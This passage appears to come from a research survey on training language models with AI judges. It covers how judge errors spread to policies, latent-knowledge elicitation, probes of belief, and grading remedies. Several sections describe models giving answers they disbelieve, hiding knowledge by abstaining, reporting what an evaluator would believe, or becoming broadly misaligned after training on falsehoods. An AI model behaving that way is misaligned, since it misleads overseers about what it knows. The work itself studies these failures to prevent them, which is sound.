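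The largest model, GPT-4.1, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level on 62% of its results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, so these errors were stable misconceptions or habits rather than slips.

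If a developer graded GPT-4.1 by its own vote on GPQA, with 80% agreement as the threshold, the model would earn reward for answers that are right only 52% of the time, which is barely better than abstaining. GPQA is much harder than the short factual questions in Yue and Vance's experiment, and GPT-4.1 is from 2025, so newer models may do better. Writing out its reasoning also helped GPT-4.1 mini, which was then wrong on 28% of its high-agreement answers.

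Checking against another company's model may not expose mistakes that the judge and the model share. In a small exploratory comparison with three Claude models, Ding found that the two smaller ones chose the same wrong answers as GPT more often than chance would explain.

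## What if the model knows better than its judge?

A judge and a policy also make many mistakes that they don't share. Suppose the policy believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the judge believes that it is Sydney. The judge then accepts only an answer that the policy believes to be false, so a reward meant to encourage honesty favours a lie on this question.

Training might lead the policy to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so that its answer is sincere but wrong. The policy might instead keep its original belief and say "Sydney" anyway. Or it might say "I don't know", like the policies in Yue and Vance's experiments that withheld capitals they could still name. A developer who reads only the answers can't tell whether the policy has changed its belief or is hiding it.

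The same conflict can arise when the judge is right. If the policy firmly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital and the judge rewards "Canberra", the policy's answers become more accurate, but they are dishonest until its belief changes.

### Reporting what the evaluator would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the theoretical problem. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't report. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. To predict that picture correctly, the system must have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and his co-authors therefore consider training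 an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People would write the training answers for simple cases, where they can see what happened. Training on these answers could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts the system's own information into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that. If the people never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers in training and differ only in later cases that people can't follow. But if the people make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the training answers better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

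Christiano and colleagues discuss labelling mistakes only in an appendix, because the problem they study remains even with perfect labels. For a developer who trains a model on an AI judge's grades, these mistakes matter from the start. If a policy knows the answers to 100 questions and its judge is wrong about five of them, the policy scores 95 points by stating its own beliefs and 100 by giving the answers it predicts the judge believes.

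This shows which behaviour scores higher, but not which one the policy will learn. To earn the extra points on new questions, the policy has to predict the judge's mistakes, which is hard when they are scattered misconceptions. Yue and Vance's policies mostly failed to predict them. Popular misconceptions might be easier to predict, because the policy has probably read them many times. It could then learn a general rule, such as preferring the common answer to the correct one.

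### Strong models with weaker supervisors

A strong model does not necessarily copy all the errors of a weaker supervisor. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, as they report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Plain fine-tuning left GPT-4 far below its full ability. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the researchers added a confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. According to For Our Posterity's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a summary by a member of the project, the strong model gave correct answers even on hard problems that the small one failed.

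The confidence loss reinforces whatever the strong model already predicts. It would help the model keep the correct answer, "Canberra", when the judge is mistaken, but also the wrong answer, "Sydney", when the judge is right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore stresses the need to check whether the strong model knows the right answer.

Later theory says more about which errors the strong model picks up. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students that learn in a linear way, such as a simple regression on fixed features. In the simplest version of their model, the supervisor's error has a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't, and the student inherits only what it can represent:

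student's error = error with correct labels + the supervisor's representable error

All three terms are mean squared errors. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error.

The formula doesn't apply directly to judge training, because fine-tuning a language model isn't linear. But it fits Yue and Vance's finding that a judge's errors spread to new questions mainly when the errors follow a pattern the policy can recognise. The formula also gives no reason to expect training to filter out a false belief about Sydney, since a language model can easily represent that belief.

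More grades from the same judge wouldn't solve this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, training a strong model on biased labels doesn't produce an estimate that converges to the truth as the amount of data grows.

A developer without correct answers may be unable to tell whether the policy has improved on its judge. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, but different true answers. In one, the student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Only correct labels distinguish the two cases. They also cite Goel and colleagues' finding that the gains from weak supervision depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

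### How to measure belief

All of this work concerns accuracy. To find out whether a policy is stating things it disbelieves, researchers need a way to measure its beliefs other than asking it the same question again.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed three kinds of test while trying to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The examples in this table are invented:

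| Test | Sign of belief | Example for "Sydney is the capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | The model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it | It sends a traveller to Sydney to visit parliament |
| Robustness | The model keeps the claim when someone challenges it | It still says Sydney after a user cites an atlas |
| Internal representation | The claim looks like a true statement inside the network | A truthfulness probe scores it as true |

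A truthfulness probe is a small statistical model that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. They can then use that sum to score any new statement, and a higher score means the language model seems to represent the statement as true.

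Slocum and colleagues found that telling a model a false fact in its prompt changed its answers but not its apparent belief. The model abandoned the claim when challenged, and represented it internally in a different way from facts it really knew. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true often produced something like belief, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A reward for one short answer carries much less information than thousands of varied documents, so it seems more likely to change what a model says than what it believes, although the study didn't test rewards.

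The three kinds of test can also give conflicting results. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Two challenges for ELK*, a reply to the Alignment Research Center, raises the related difficulty of telling a model's beliefs apart from its other internal representations.

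### Fine-tuning on answers the model disbelieves

Training a model to say "Sydney" while it still believes the answer is "Canberra" may affect more than that one answer. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and her co-authors tested whether false but harmless answers have the same effect.

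They used school mathematics problems, trivia, cooking questions and the rules of sports. For each subject, they followed four steps:

1. They told a model to answer the questions wrongly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong.
2. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels.
3. They removed the instruction to answer wrongly, which left only questions and answers.
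4. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level, and on a set of correct answers for comparison.

One trivia question asked where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. In sample answers from a smaller Qwen model, the answer was Madrid at the mildest level and London at the middle level. At the most extreme level, the model answered that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models two sets of questions unrelated to the training subjects and counted the misaligned answers. The "Betley" set comes from the paper that first described emergent misalignment, and the other from work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Among models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the less the model believed the answers before fine-tuning, the more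 misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation had a strength above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions. The models' general ability changed little, so a loss of ability can't explain the result.

Three measures of what the models had learned gave different results:

| Measure | After training on very wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Open answers to new questions | As wrong as the training answers |
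| Probabilities in a multiple-choice test | Still favour the true answer |
| Truthfulness probe | Wrong answers become hard to tell from true ones |

The multiple-choice test suggests that the models still had the correct information, while the probe suggests that training had partly changed how they represented it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this mismatch "internal inconsistency" and propose that it causes the misalignment.

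The answers that the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd, which leaves another possible explanation for the results in this part of the study. Someone who says that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the sea isn't trying to be helpful, and a model might learn to be unhelpful from such answers instead of reacting to a conflict with its beliefs.

### The same falsehood in two framings

Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing models trained on the same false claim. The researchers started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed before training. They dropped the other eight because the model had no belief for training to contradict.

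For each of the 12 facts, the researchers built three sets of answers to everyday questions about the topic. One set stated the truth. For the "instructed" set, they told a model to answer on the basis of a false claim, for example that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the "immersive" set, they instead gave the model a description of a world in which Remain had won and told it that it knew this to be true. They again deleted these instructions before training.

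After training on either false set, the models stated the false version. To measure how much of the original belief remained, the researchers used the probe's scores for matched true and false statements:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated text

A large positive value means that the model still represents the true claim as more true than the false one it now makes. A value near zero or below means that it no longer does.

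Among the models trained on the instructed sets, misalignment correlated with surviving belief at 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The 0.96 appears to exclude the fact about Pluto, whose model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. The 0.77 is imprecise because it is based on only about a dozen facts, and the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9.

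The immersive sets led to less misalignment than the instructed sets on 11 of the 12 facts. On the other fact, about mitochondria, the two tied on the AISI questions, but the immersive set did better on the Betley questions. Most of the models trained on immersive sets had a surviving belief below zero, so they seemed to have accepted the false version. When models had the same level of surviving belief, those trained on immersive sets were also less misaligned than those trained on instructed sets.

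This is good evidence that a falsehood does more damage when the model keeps its original belief, but the framing could have had its own effects. The model that wrote the instructed answers had been told to deceive, which may have affected its wording. A simple word-count classifier told the two false sets apart with 89% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it hadn't seen, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the two sets don't seem to differ in vocabulary in a way that holds across facts. However, a measure of sycophancy based on the untrained model's activations was higher for the instructed answers on all seven facts checked. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects the framing or the misalignment it produces.

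A developer probably wouldn't catch such data in advance. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any false set, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2% as harmful. A judge that made the same factual mistake would have even less basis for flagging the answers.

### Does this apply to training with a judge?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which makes a supplied answer more probable even if the model would never have given it. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model itself produces.

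If the model knows better than its judge, the effect should be weaker. In the fine-tuning experiments, misalignment was worst where the model most strongly disbelieved the answers, but a policy seldom samples such answers. With eight samples per visit and five visits to a question, an answer that the policy gives once in a thousand attempts has about a 4% chance of appearing at least once, compared with about 99% for an answer it gives one time in ten. A mistaken judge would therefore mostly reward falsehoods that the policy already finds somewhat plausible, which did the least damage in those experiments.

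The protection isn't complete, because a policy may occasionally give an answer that it would reject if asked directly. It might say "Sydney" because the city appears so often in text about Australia. A mistaken judge would then reward that answer, and GRPO strongly reinforces an answer when it is the only one in its group to be rewarded. Yue and Vance found that policies memorised the wrong answers a lenient judge had rewarded, each for its own training question. Their finding covers what the policies said and doesn't show whether they still believed something else.

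A judge that is usually right should also reduce the effect, because it rewards many honest answers for each falsehood, while the false training sets contained no true answers. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that adding ordinary data can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. Models trained on such mixtures passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the harmful part of their training data.

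A KL penalty makes it harder for the policy to move away from its original answers, and a reward for abstaining gives it an alternative to repeating the judge's falsehood. But a policy that says "I don't know" about a capital it can name is still misreporting its knowledge. It is unknown whether this kind of dishonesty has wider effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list training a model to withhold information among the cases they have yet to study.

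Using reinforcement learning doesn't rule out emergent misalignment either. In a 2026 paper by Jørgenvåg and colleagues, it arose from rewards with no harmful content.

A short run with a strong KL penalty and a judge that is mostly right would probably cause much less misalignment than fine-tuning on falsehoods did. The risk should be greater if the judge is consistently wrong about a subject that the policy knows well but sometimes gets wrong. This could happen when an outdated judge grades a newer policy, since the policy may firmly believe the new facts but occasionally give the old ones.

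### Experiments that reward false statements

No published experiment seems to have used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a judge with an implanted false belief. The closest is *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), which rewards a model for acting on false facts that its judge doesn't believe. The aim was a single model that would treat any statement placed between special tags in its prompt as its own knowledge. Researchers could then study how the model behaves when it believes something false, such as that nobody is testing it.

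Sutradhar and Roger first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, and put the relevant fact in tags before each document. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. A judge read each response, including the written reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the model acted as though the fact were true and never mentioned the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. They also mixed in ordinary prompts and rewarded answers that matched the original model's.

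They tested how far this carried over to false claims from two public datasets, choosing claims that the original Qwen3-8B rejected. One was that Kuching, a city in Malaysia, is a province of Taiwan. Before the GRPO stage, the Qwen and Llama models acted on about 55% of these claims without citing the prompt. After it, models from three families did so for 74% to 100% of them. Rewards can therefore make a model assert claims it would otherwise reject, at least if earlier training has made such assertions common enough to earn a reward. In this experiment, however, the prompt also supplied the false claim, which a mistaken judge wouldn't do.

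It is less clear whether the models believed the claims. Sutradhar and Roger used a method called a Jacobian lens to translate activations from the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model read a false fact, but rarely when the trained model did. They were already rare before the GRPO stage, so the rewards can't have caused the drop. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the rewards may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the tags. When they tried the document stage on Qwen3.6-27B, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used, the model acted on about 90% of false facts but cited the prompt in most of those cases.

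*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a judge grades an AI agent's beliefs directly. At each turn, the agent writes down what it believes about its situation before it acts. The judge checks those statements against a description of the real situation that the agent can't see, and part of the reward depends on whether they are true. Because the judge is given the right answer, this set-up can't show what happens when the judge is wrong.

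Researchers could test this directly with existing tools. They could implant a false fact in a judge with synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did with Llama, and confirm that the judge's verdicts follow it. They would then train two copies of a policy that knows the truth, one with the altered judge and one with the original. Afterwards, they would use a truthfulness probe to measure how much of the policy's belief survived, and the Betley and AISI questions to check whether its behaviour had changed elsewhere. They would also need to record how often the policy states the falsehood before training, because the altered judge can't reward a falsehood the policy never states.

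## Which changes to the grading help?

Raising a judge's cutoff reduces false accepts but adds false rejects, so a remedy has to reduce one without adding the other. The table compares several graders on new PopQA questions, using results from Yue and Vance. "Capitals refused" is the share of former-state capitals that a policy knew before training and refused to give afterwards.

| Grader | Llama, wrong answers | Llama, true reward | Llama, capitals refused | Qwen policy, wrong answers | Qwen policy, true reward | Qwen policy, capitals refused |
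|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11% | 83.7 | 2% | 10% | 71.4 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, default cut | 18% | 81.7 | 0% | 31% | 65.5 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut | under 1% | 69.0 | 98% | 2% | 66.9 | 82% |
| Majority of five judges, 35% cut | under 1% | 67.6 | 95% | 1% | 65.5 | 85% |
| OLMo judge, default cut | 12% | 83.5 | 12% | 17% | 71.9 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 84.2 | 0% | 8% | 72.8 | 0% |
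| Qwen judge shown the correct answer, default cut | 9% | 85.9 | 0% | 7% | 72.6 | 0% |

### Showing the judge the correct answer

Giving the Qwen judge the correct answer removed most of both kinds of error. Policies trained on its grades still named capitals correctly and scored 3.1 points higher than policies trained on their own vote. They also did better on PopQA than policies graded directly against the answer key, probably because a judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently.

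Further gains are limited because the policy lacks the knowledge to answer some questions. Yue and Vance calculate that perfect grading, followed perfectly, would yield 89.9 points with Llama and 79.2 with Qwen on these questions. Grading by the judge that was shown the correct answer yielded 85.9 and 72.6.

This remedy needs a correct answer for every training question, which many open-ended questions don't have. Training can also fail, as in one of the two Qwen runs on NaturalQuestions-Open, which ended with a policy that refused every question. Lee and colleagues also found that a judge may override a reference answer when it is highly confident that the answer is wrong.

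### Checking claims against documents

If nobody has written down the correct answers, a grader can look for evidence instead. For a long answer, this usually takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false.
2. A search program finds passages about each claim, on the web or in a stored collection.
3. A language model compares the claim with the passages.
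4. The training program combines the verdicts into a reward, often the share of claims that the passages support.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a policy can raise its share of supported claims by saying less. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), one version of the reward therefore also includes the number of supported claims and a judge's score for relevance.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, used the model being trained as its own judge. The model split its answers into claims, compared them with an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and rated how informative each claim was so that very short answers would not score well. After training, the average share of supported claims rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. A model can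 help correct itself this way because comparing a claim with a passage is a reading task, which it may do well even where its memory is wrong.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a simpler reward. A 32-billion-parameter model reads the whole answer alongside the retrieved passages and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with two alternatives. The table gives the percentage of wrong claims in long answers, the percentage of wrong short answers, and the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality.

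| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of quality, no documents | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Claim-by-claim support | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| No contradiction | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The judge without documents rated overall quality from 0 to 10, so this comparison doesn't show how a judge asked only about accuracy would do. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one sample answer, that judge's score rose by only 0.1, so a judge of overall quality may give little weight to factual accuracy.

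With the contradiction reward, biographies became much shorter, averaging 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the policy abstained on 55% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy hardly changed (20.2% before, 20.6% after). As in Yue and Vance's experiments, training mostly taught the policy when to answer.

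"I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it always gets the maximum reward of 1. Only the KL penalty pushes the policy to keep answering. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative responses.

Searching for evidence also takes a lot of computing power. The researchers collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training, and ran four copies of the 32-billion-parameter model on eight data-centre processors. Reading each answer in one pass was still two to four times as fast as checking it claim by claim.

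Another way to save time is to train a smaller grader on the verdicts. For *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers had a 72-billion-parameter model check claims against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, then trained a reward model on the results. If such a model grades without looking anything up, its verdicts again depend on what it learned in training, including anything now out of date.

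Grading against documents can also correct the reasoning that leads to an answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), a model compares each sentence of the policy's reasoning with evidence. If the whole response has an advantage of +0.73 but one sentence contradicts the evidence, the words in that sentence get −0.73 instead. Training then no longer rewards false statements that lead to a correct answer.

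### When the documents are missing or wrong

A grader can require the documents to support a claim, or only require them not to contradict it. The two rules produce different errors when a search fails. In this invented example, the question is again the capital of Australia:

| Answer | What the search finds | Support required | No contradiction required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Nothing relevant | Reject | Accept |
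| Sydney | Nothing relevant | Reject | Accept |
| Canberra | A page that wrongly says Sydney | Reject | Reject |
| Sydney | A page that wrongly says Sydney | Accept | Accept |

If the search finds nothing relevant for any answer in a group, the contradiction rule gives every answer 1 and the policy learns nothing from that group. The support rule gives every claim 0, and if "I don't know" earns 0.5, the policy learns to abstain. A collection with little material on a subject could therefore create a blind spot, much as a judge's doubts do. Nobody seems to have tested this. Wen and colleagues penalised claims that the documents neither supported nor contradicted, and the share of biography requests their Qwen policy responded to fell from 73% to 59%, but their results don't show whether gaps in Wikipedia caused the drop.

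Good documents don't guarantee a good verdict either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested fact-checkers on collections so small that almost any search found the evidence. Mistakes still occurred when the fact-checkers read the evidence or when the system validated their verdicts, and another search can't fix those.

AI judges have more trouble checking claims when the evidence is long or scattered. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading information on Japanese social media. Scores fell when the models had to search longer or multiple sources for the relevant content. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. A reward averaged over all claims could therefore look reliable even though it is least reliable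 on the claims that matter most.

False pages are a harder problem, because a grader that reads them correctly will still give the wrong verdict. The judge's prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes the warning "Retrieval relevance is not evidence of truth" and an instruction to report conflicting evidence instead of letting repeated or copied passages outweigh it. That instruction could help when the search finds both a true page and several copies of a false one, but not when it finds only the false one.

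A collection can also go out of date, like a list of correct answers. The usual tests for long answers may not reveal such errors, because they also compare claims with retrieved text. If the training and test documents contain the same mistake, the policy gets credit for repeating it.

### Asking several judges

A jury takes the majority verdict of several judges. This removes errors that the judges make independently, because at least three judges out of five have to make the same mistake at once. The table shows how often a jury of five would reject right answers if its members each rejected a given share of them:

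| Each judge rejects | Jury rejects, independent errors | Jury rejects, same answers doubted by all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 60% | 68% | 60% |

Taking a majority vote among several judges doesn't help if they all mark the same answers wrong. If each judge rejects more than half of the right answers to some kind of question, the vote will reject a larger share of them than a single judge would, even when the judges' errors are independent.

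Yue and Vance built a jury from their five smaller judges, with the cutoffs set so that the jury accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The jury separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members did, as measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The jury's AUROC was 0.96 on the Qwen policy's answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for the single judges, and 0.90 on the Llama policy's answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.87.

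Despite this better ranking, the jury rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states from the Qwen policy and 10 of the 12 from the Llama policy. The trained policies refused 85% and 95% of new questions about such capitals, respectively. The judges come from different companies but tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time, compared with 17–29% when the first judge accepted the answer.

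A less strict jury might do better. Yue and Vance also set the jury's cut so that it accepted as many wrong answers as the single judges did at their 50% cut. The jury then rejected 16% of the Qwen policy's right answers, compared with 26–29% for the single judges. For Llama, it rejected 30%, compared with 41–43%. It rejected only two and four of the twelve former-state answers. Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with this jury.

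Asking the same judge several times is cheaper but removes fewer mistakes. One set-up in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* sends a judge the same prompt five times, with the passages in a different order each time. That can average out careless reading, but a judge with a misconception would repeat it in all five votes.

### Using a stronger judge

Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded without seeing the correct answers, and the policies trained on its grades did not refuse any of the capitals they had known. They also gave about as few wrong answers as policies trained with the answer key. Policies trained with the lenient Qwen judge also kept answering the capitals they had known, but they hardly abstained at all.

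Sonnet's advantage seems to be that it worked without a strict cutoff. It rated each answer on a five-level scale, and answers in the top two levels earned the reward. No run tested Sonnet with a cutoff strict enough to accept only 35% of answers. At that cutoff, even a perfect judge would have to reject about half of the right answers, so Sonnet could also have created a blind spot.

A much larger judge isn't always necessary. On PopQA, policies trained with the OLMo judge at its default cut came within a point of those trained with Sonnet. The OLMo judge accepted only about a fifth of the wrong answers there, far fewer than the Qwen judge. But Llama still lost 12% of the former-state capitals when trained with the OLMo judge. A developer with a small set of labelled answers could compare several judges before paying for the largest.

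### Changing the prompt or the reward for abstaining

Stricter wording takes almost no extra effort, but it barely changed the Qwen judge's verdicts. When Yue and Vance told the judge to be certain, it accepted 68% of the Qwen policy's answers instead of 70%, and it rejected slightly more correct answers from both policies. Requiring the judge to answer the question first helped far more in Zhou's arithmetic experiments, though it can't help when the judge's own answer is a misconception.

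Another option is to leave the judge lenient and increase the reward for "I don't know". Yue and Vance raised it from 0.5 to 0.85, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more than 85% likely to accept the answer. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, a step that can cancel the effect of a larger reward.

| Policy | Grader | Reward for "I don't know" | Abstains | Wrong | Capitals refused |
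|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Answer key | 0.85 | 38% | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen | Qwen judge, default cut | 0.85 | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| Qwen | Qwen judge, 35% cut | 0.5 | 63% | 4% | 82% |
| Llama | Answer key | 0.85 | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| Llama | Qwen judge, default cut | 0.85 | 5% | 26% | 1% |
| Llama | Qwen judge, 35% cut | 0.5 | 61% | 3% | 98% |

(These wrong answers are higher than in the opening table because only the answer key decided which answers were right.)

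The larger reward avoided the blind spot but did not remove the false accepts. When a judge confidently accepts a wrong answer, that answer earns 1, which is more than 0.85. Only the OLMo judge with Llama as the policy came close to the answer key. Each of these results comes from one or two runs.

### Rewards read from a model's activations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of the judge's work with probes of a model's activations. The researchers, from the company Goodfire AI, wanted Gemma-3-12B to find and correct its own false claims. Their method has four stages:

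1. Gemma answers questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, marks the factual claims and uses web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated.
2. Probes learn to predict these labels from the activations of the original Gemma.
3. When a probe flags a claim, the policy decides in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it.
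4. Further probes, trained on Gemini's grades of such responses, score the retraction or correction. Reinforcement learning uses that score, multiplied by a language model's ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.

The reward probes read the original model's activations, even when they grade the trained policy's text. The policy therefore can't increase its reward just by changing its own activations, although it might still learn wording that the probes overrate. Grading a response with the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini.

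The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. The corrections themselves accounted for 13, and the other 35 came from inserting them into the text as the policy wrote it, which seems to have improved what followed. Most of the benefit therefore requires the probes to keep running after training. The 58% reduction also used the best of 32 attempted corrections.

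The method only partly solves the problem of mistaken beliefs. When Gemini labels the claims, it can use search to correct its own outdated or mistaken beliefs, though it may still misread a source or rely on one that is wrong. But the probe must predict those labels from Gemma's activations. If Gemma represents "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in the same way as a true statement, the probe can't tell them apart, however good the labels are. The probe should work best where Gemma has some internal sign of doubt, and worst on Gemma's firm misconceptions. A policy's own vote has the same weakness.

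Unlike a text-only judge, a probe has access to the model's activations. If Gemma wrote "Sydney" while its activations favoured "Canberra", a probe might detect the conflict, and the reward could discourage the lie. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether claims were supported, not whether Gemma believed them, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Checking each kind of question

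All of these graders make errors, so a developer also needs to find which errors are most likely to spread to the trained model. Yue and Vance recommend running the grader on the policy's correct answers before training and counting how many it rejects for each kind of question.

A developer can make this count without knowing the correct answers by restricting it to questions where at least 31 of the policy's 32 samples agree, since about nine in ten of those answers were right. This gave almost the same ranking of question types as the labelled count. At the strict cutoff, the judges rejected 75% of these answers about former states, compared with 46% of all these answers from one policy and 39% from the other.

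The number of rejections roughly indicates the risk. Policies trained with judges that rejected at most two of the twelve former-state answers lost no more than 12% of the new ones. With four to six rejections, the loss was between 5% and 65%, and with seven or more, it was between 28% and 98%.

The categories have to be narrow enough that familiar questions don't hide rejections on less familiar ones. Across all questions about capitals, the judges rejected only 18% of the answers that Llama was sure of, the lowest share for any of the ten kinds of question. Most of those questions were about familiar countries, which hid the rejections for former states. The count also became less useful as the cut became more lenient. Across kinds of question, its correlation with Llama's later refusals was 0.65 at the 35% cut, 0.50 at the 50% cut and 0.14 at the moderate cut.

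A developer should therefore also count refusals after training, separately for each kind of question and with enough new questions of each. Blocking "I don't know" then shows whether the policy can still correctly answer the questions it refuses.

Before any training, a probe that Yue and Vance fitted to the policy's activations could forecast refusals with an AUROC of 0.93, but it did so mostly by detecting the policy's own uncertainty.

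A probe can also have a high AUROC while missing every refusal in one category. Suppose a policy refuses 200 of 750 test questions, including 11 about former states. If a probe ranks the other 189 above every answered question but ranks those 11 below every answered question, its AUROC is 189/200, or 0.945. The forecast is more useful if the developer averages it within each kind of question.

If a check finds a doubtful category, the developer may not have to replace the judge. At the moderate cut, accepting the twelve right answers about former states was enough to save nearly all of that category, and looking up a dozen answers takes much less work than labelling all 750 training questions. Yue and Vance made this change to identify the cause of the loss, so it still needs testing as a repair on categories that a developer finds through the count.
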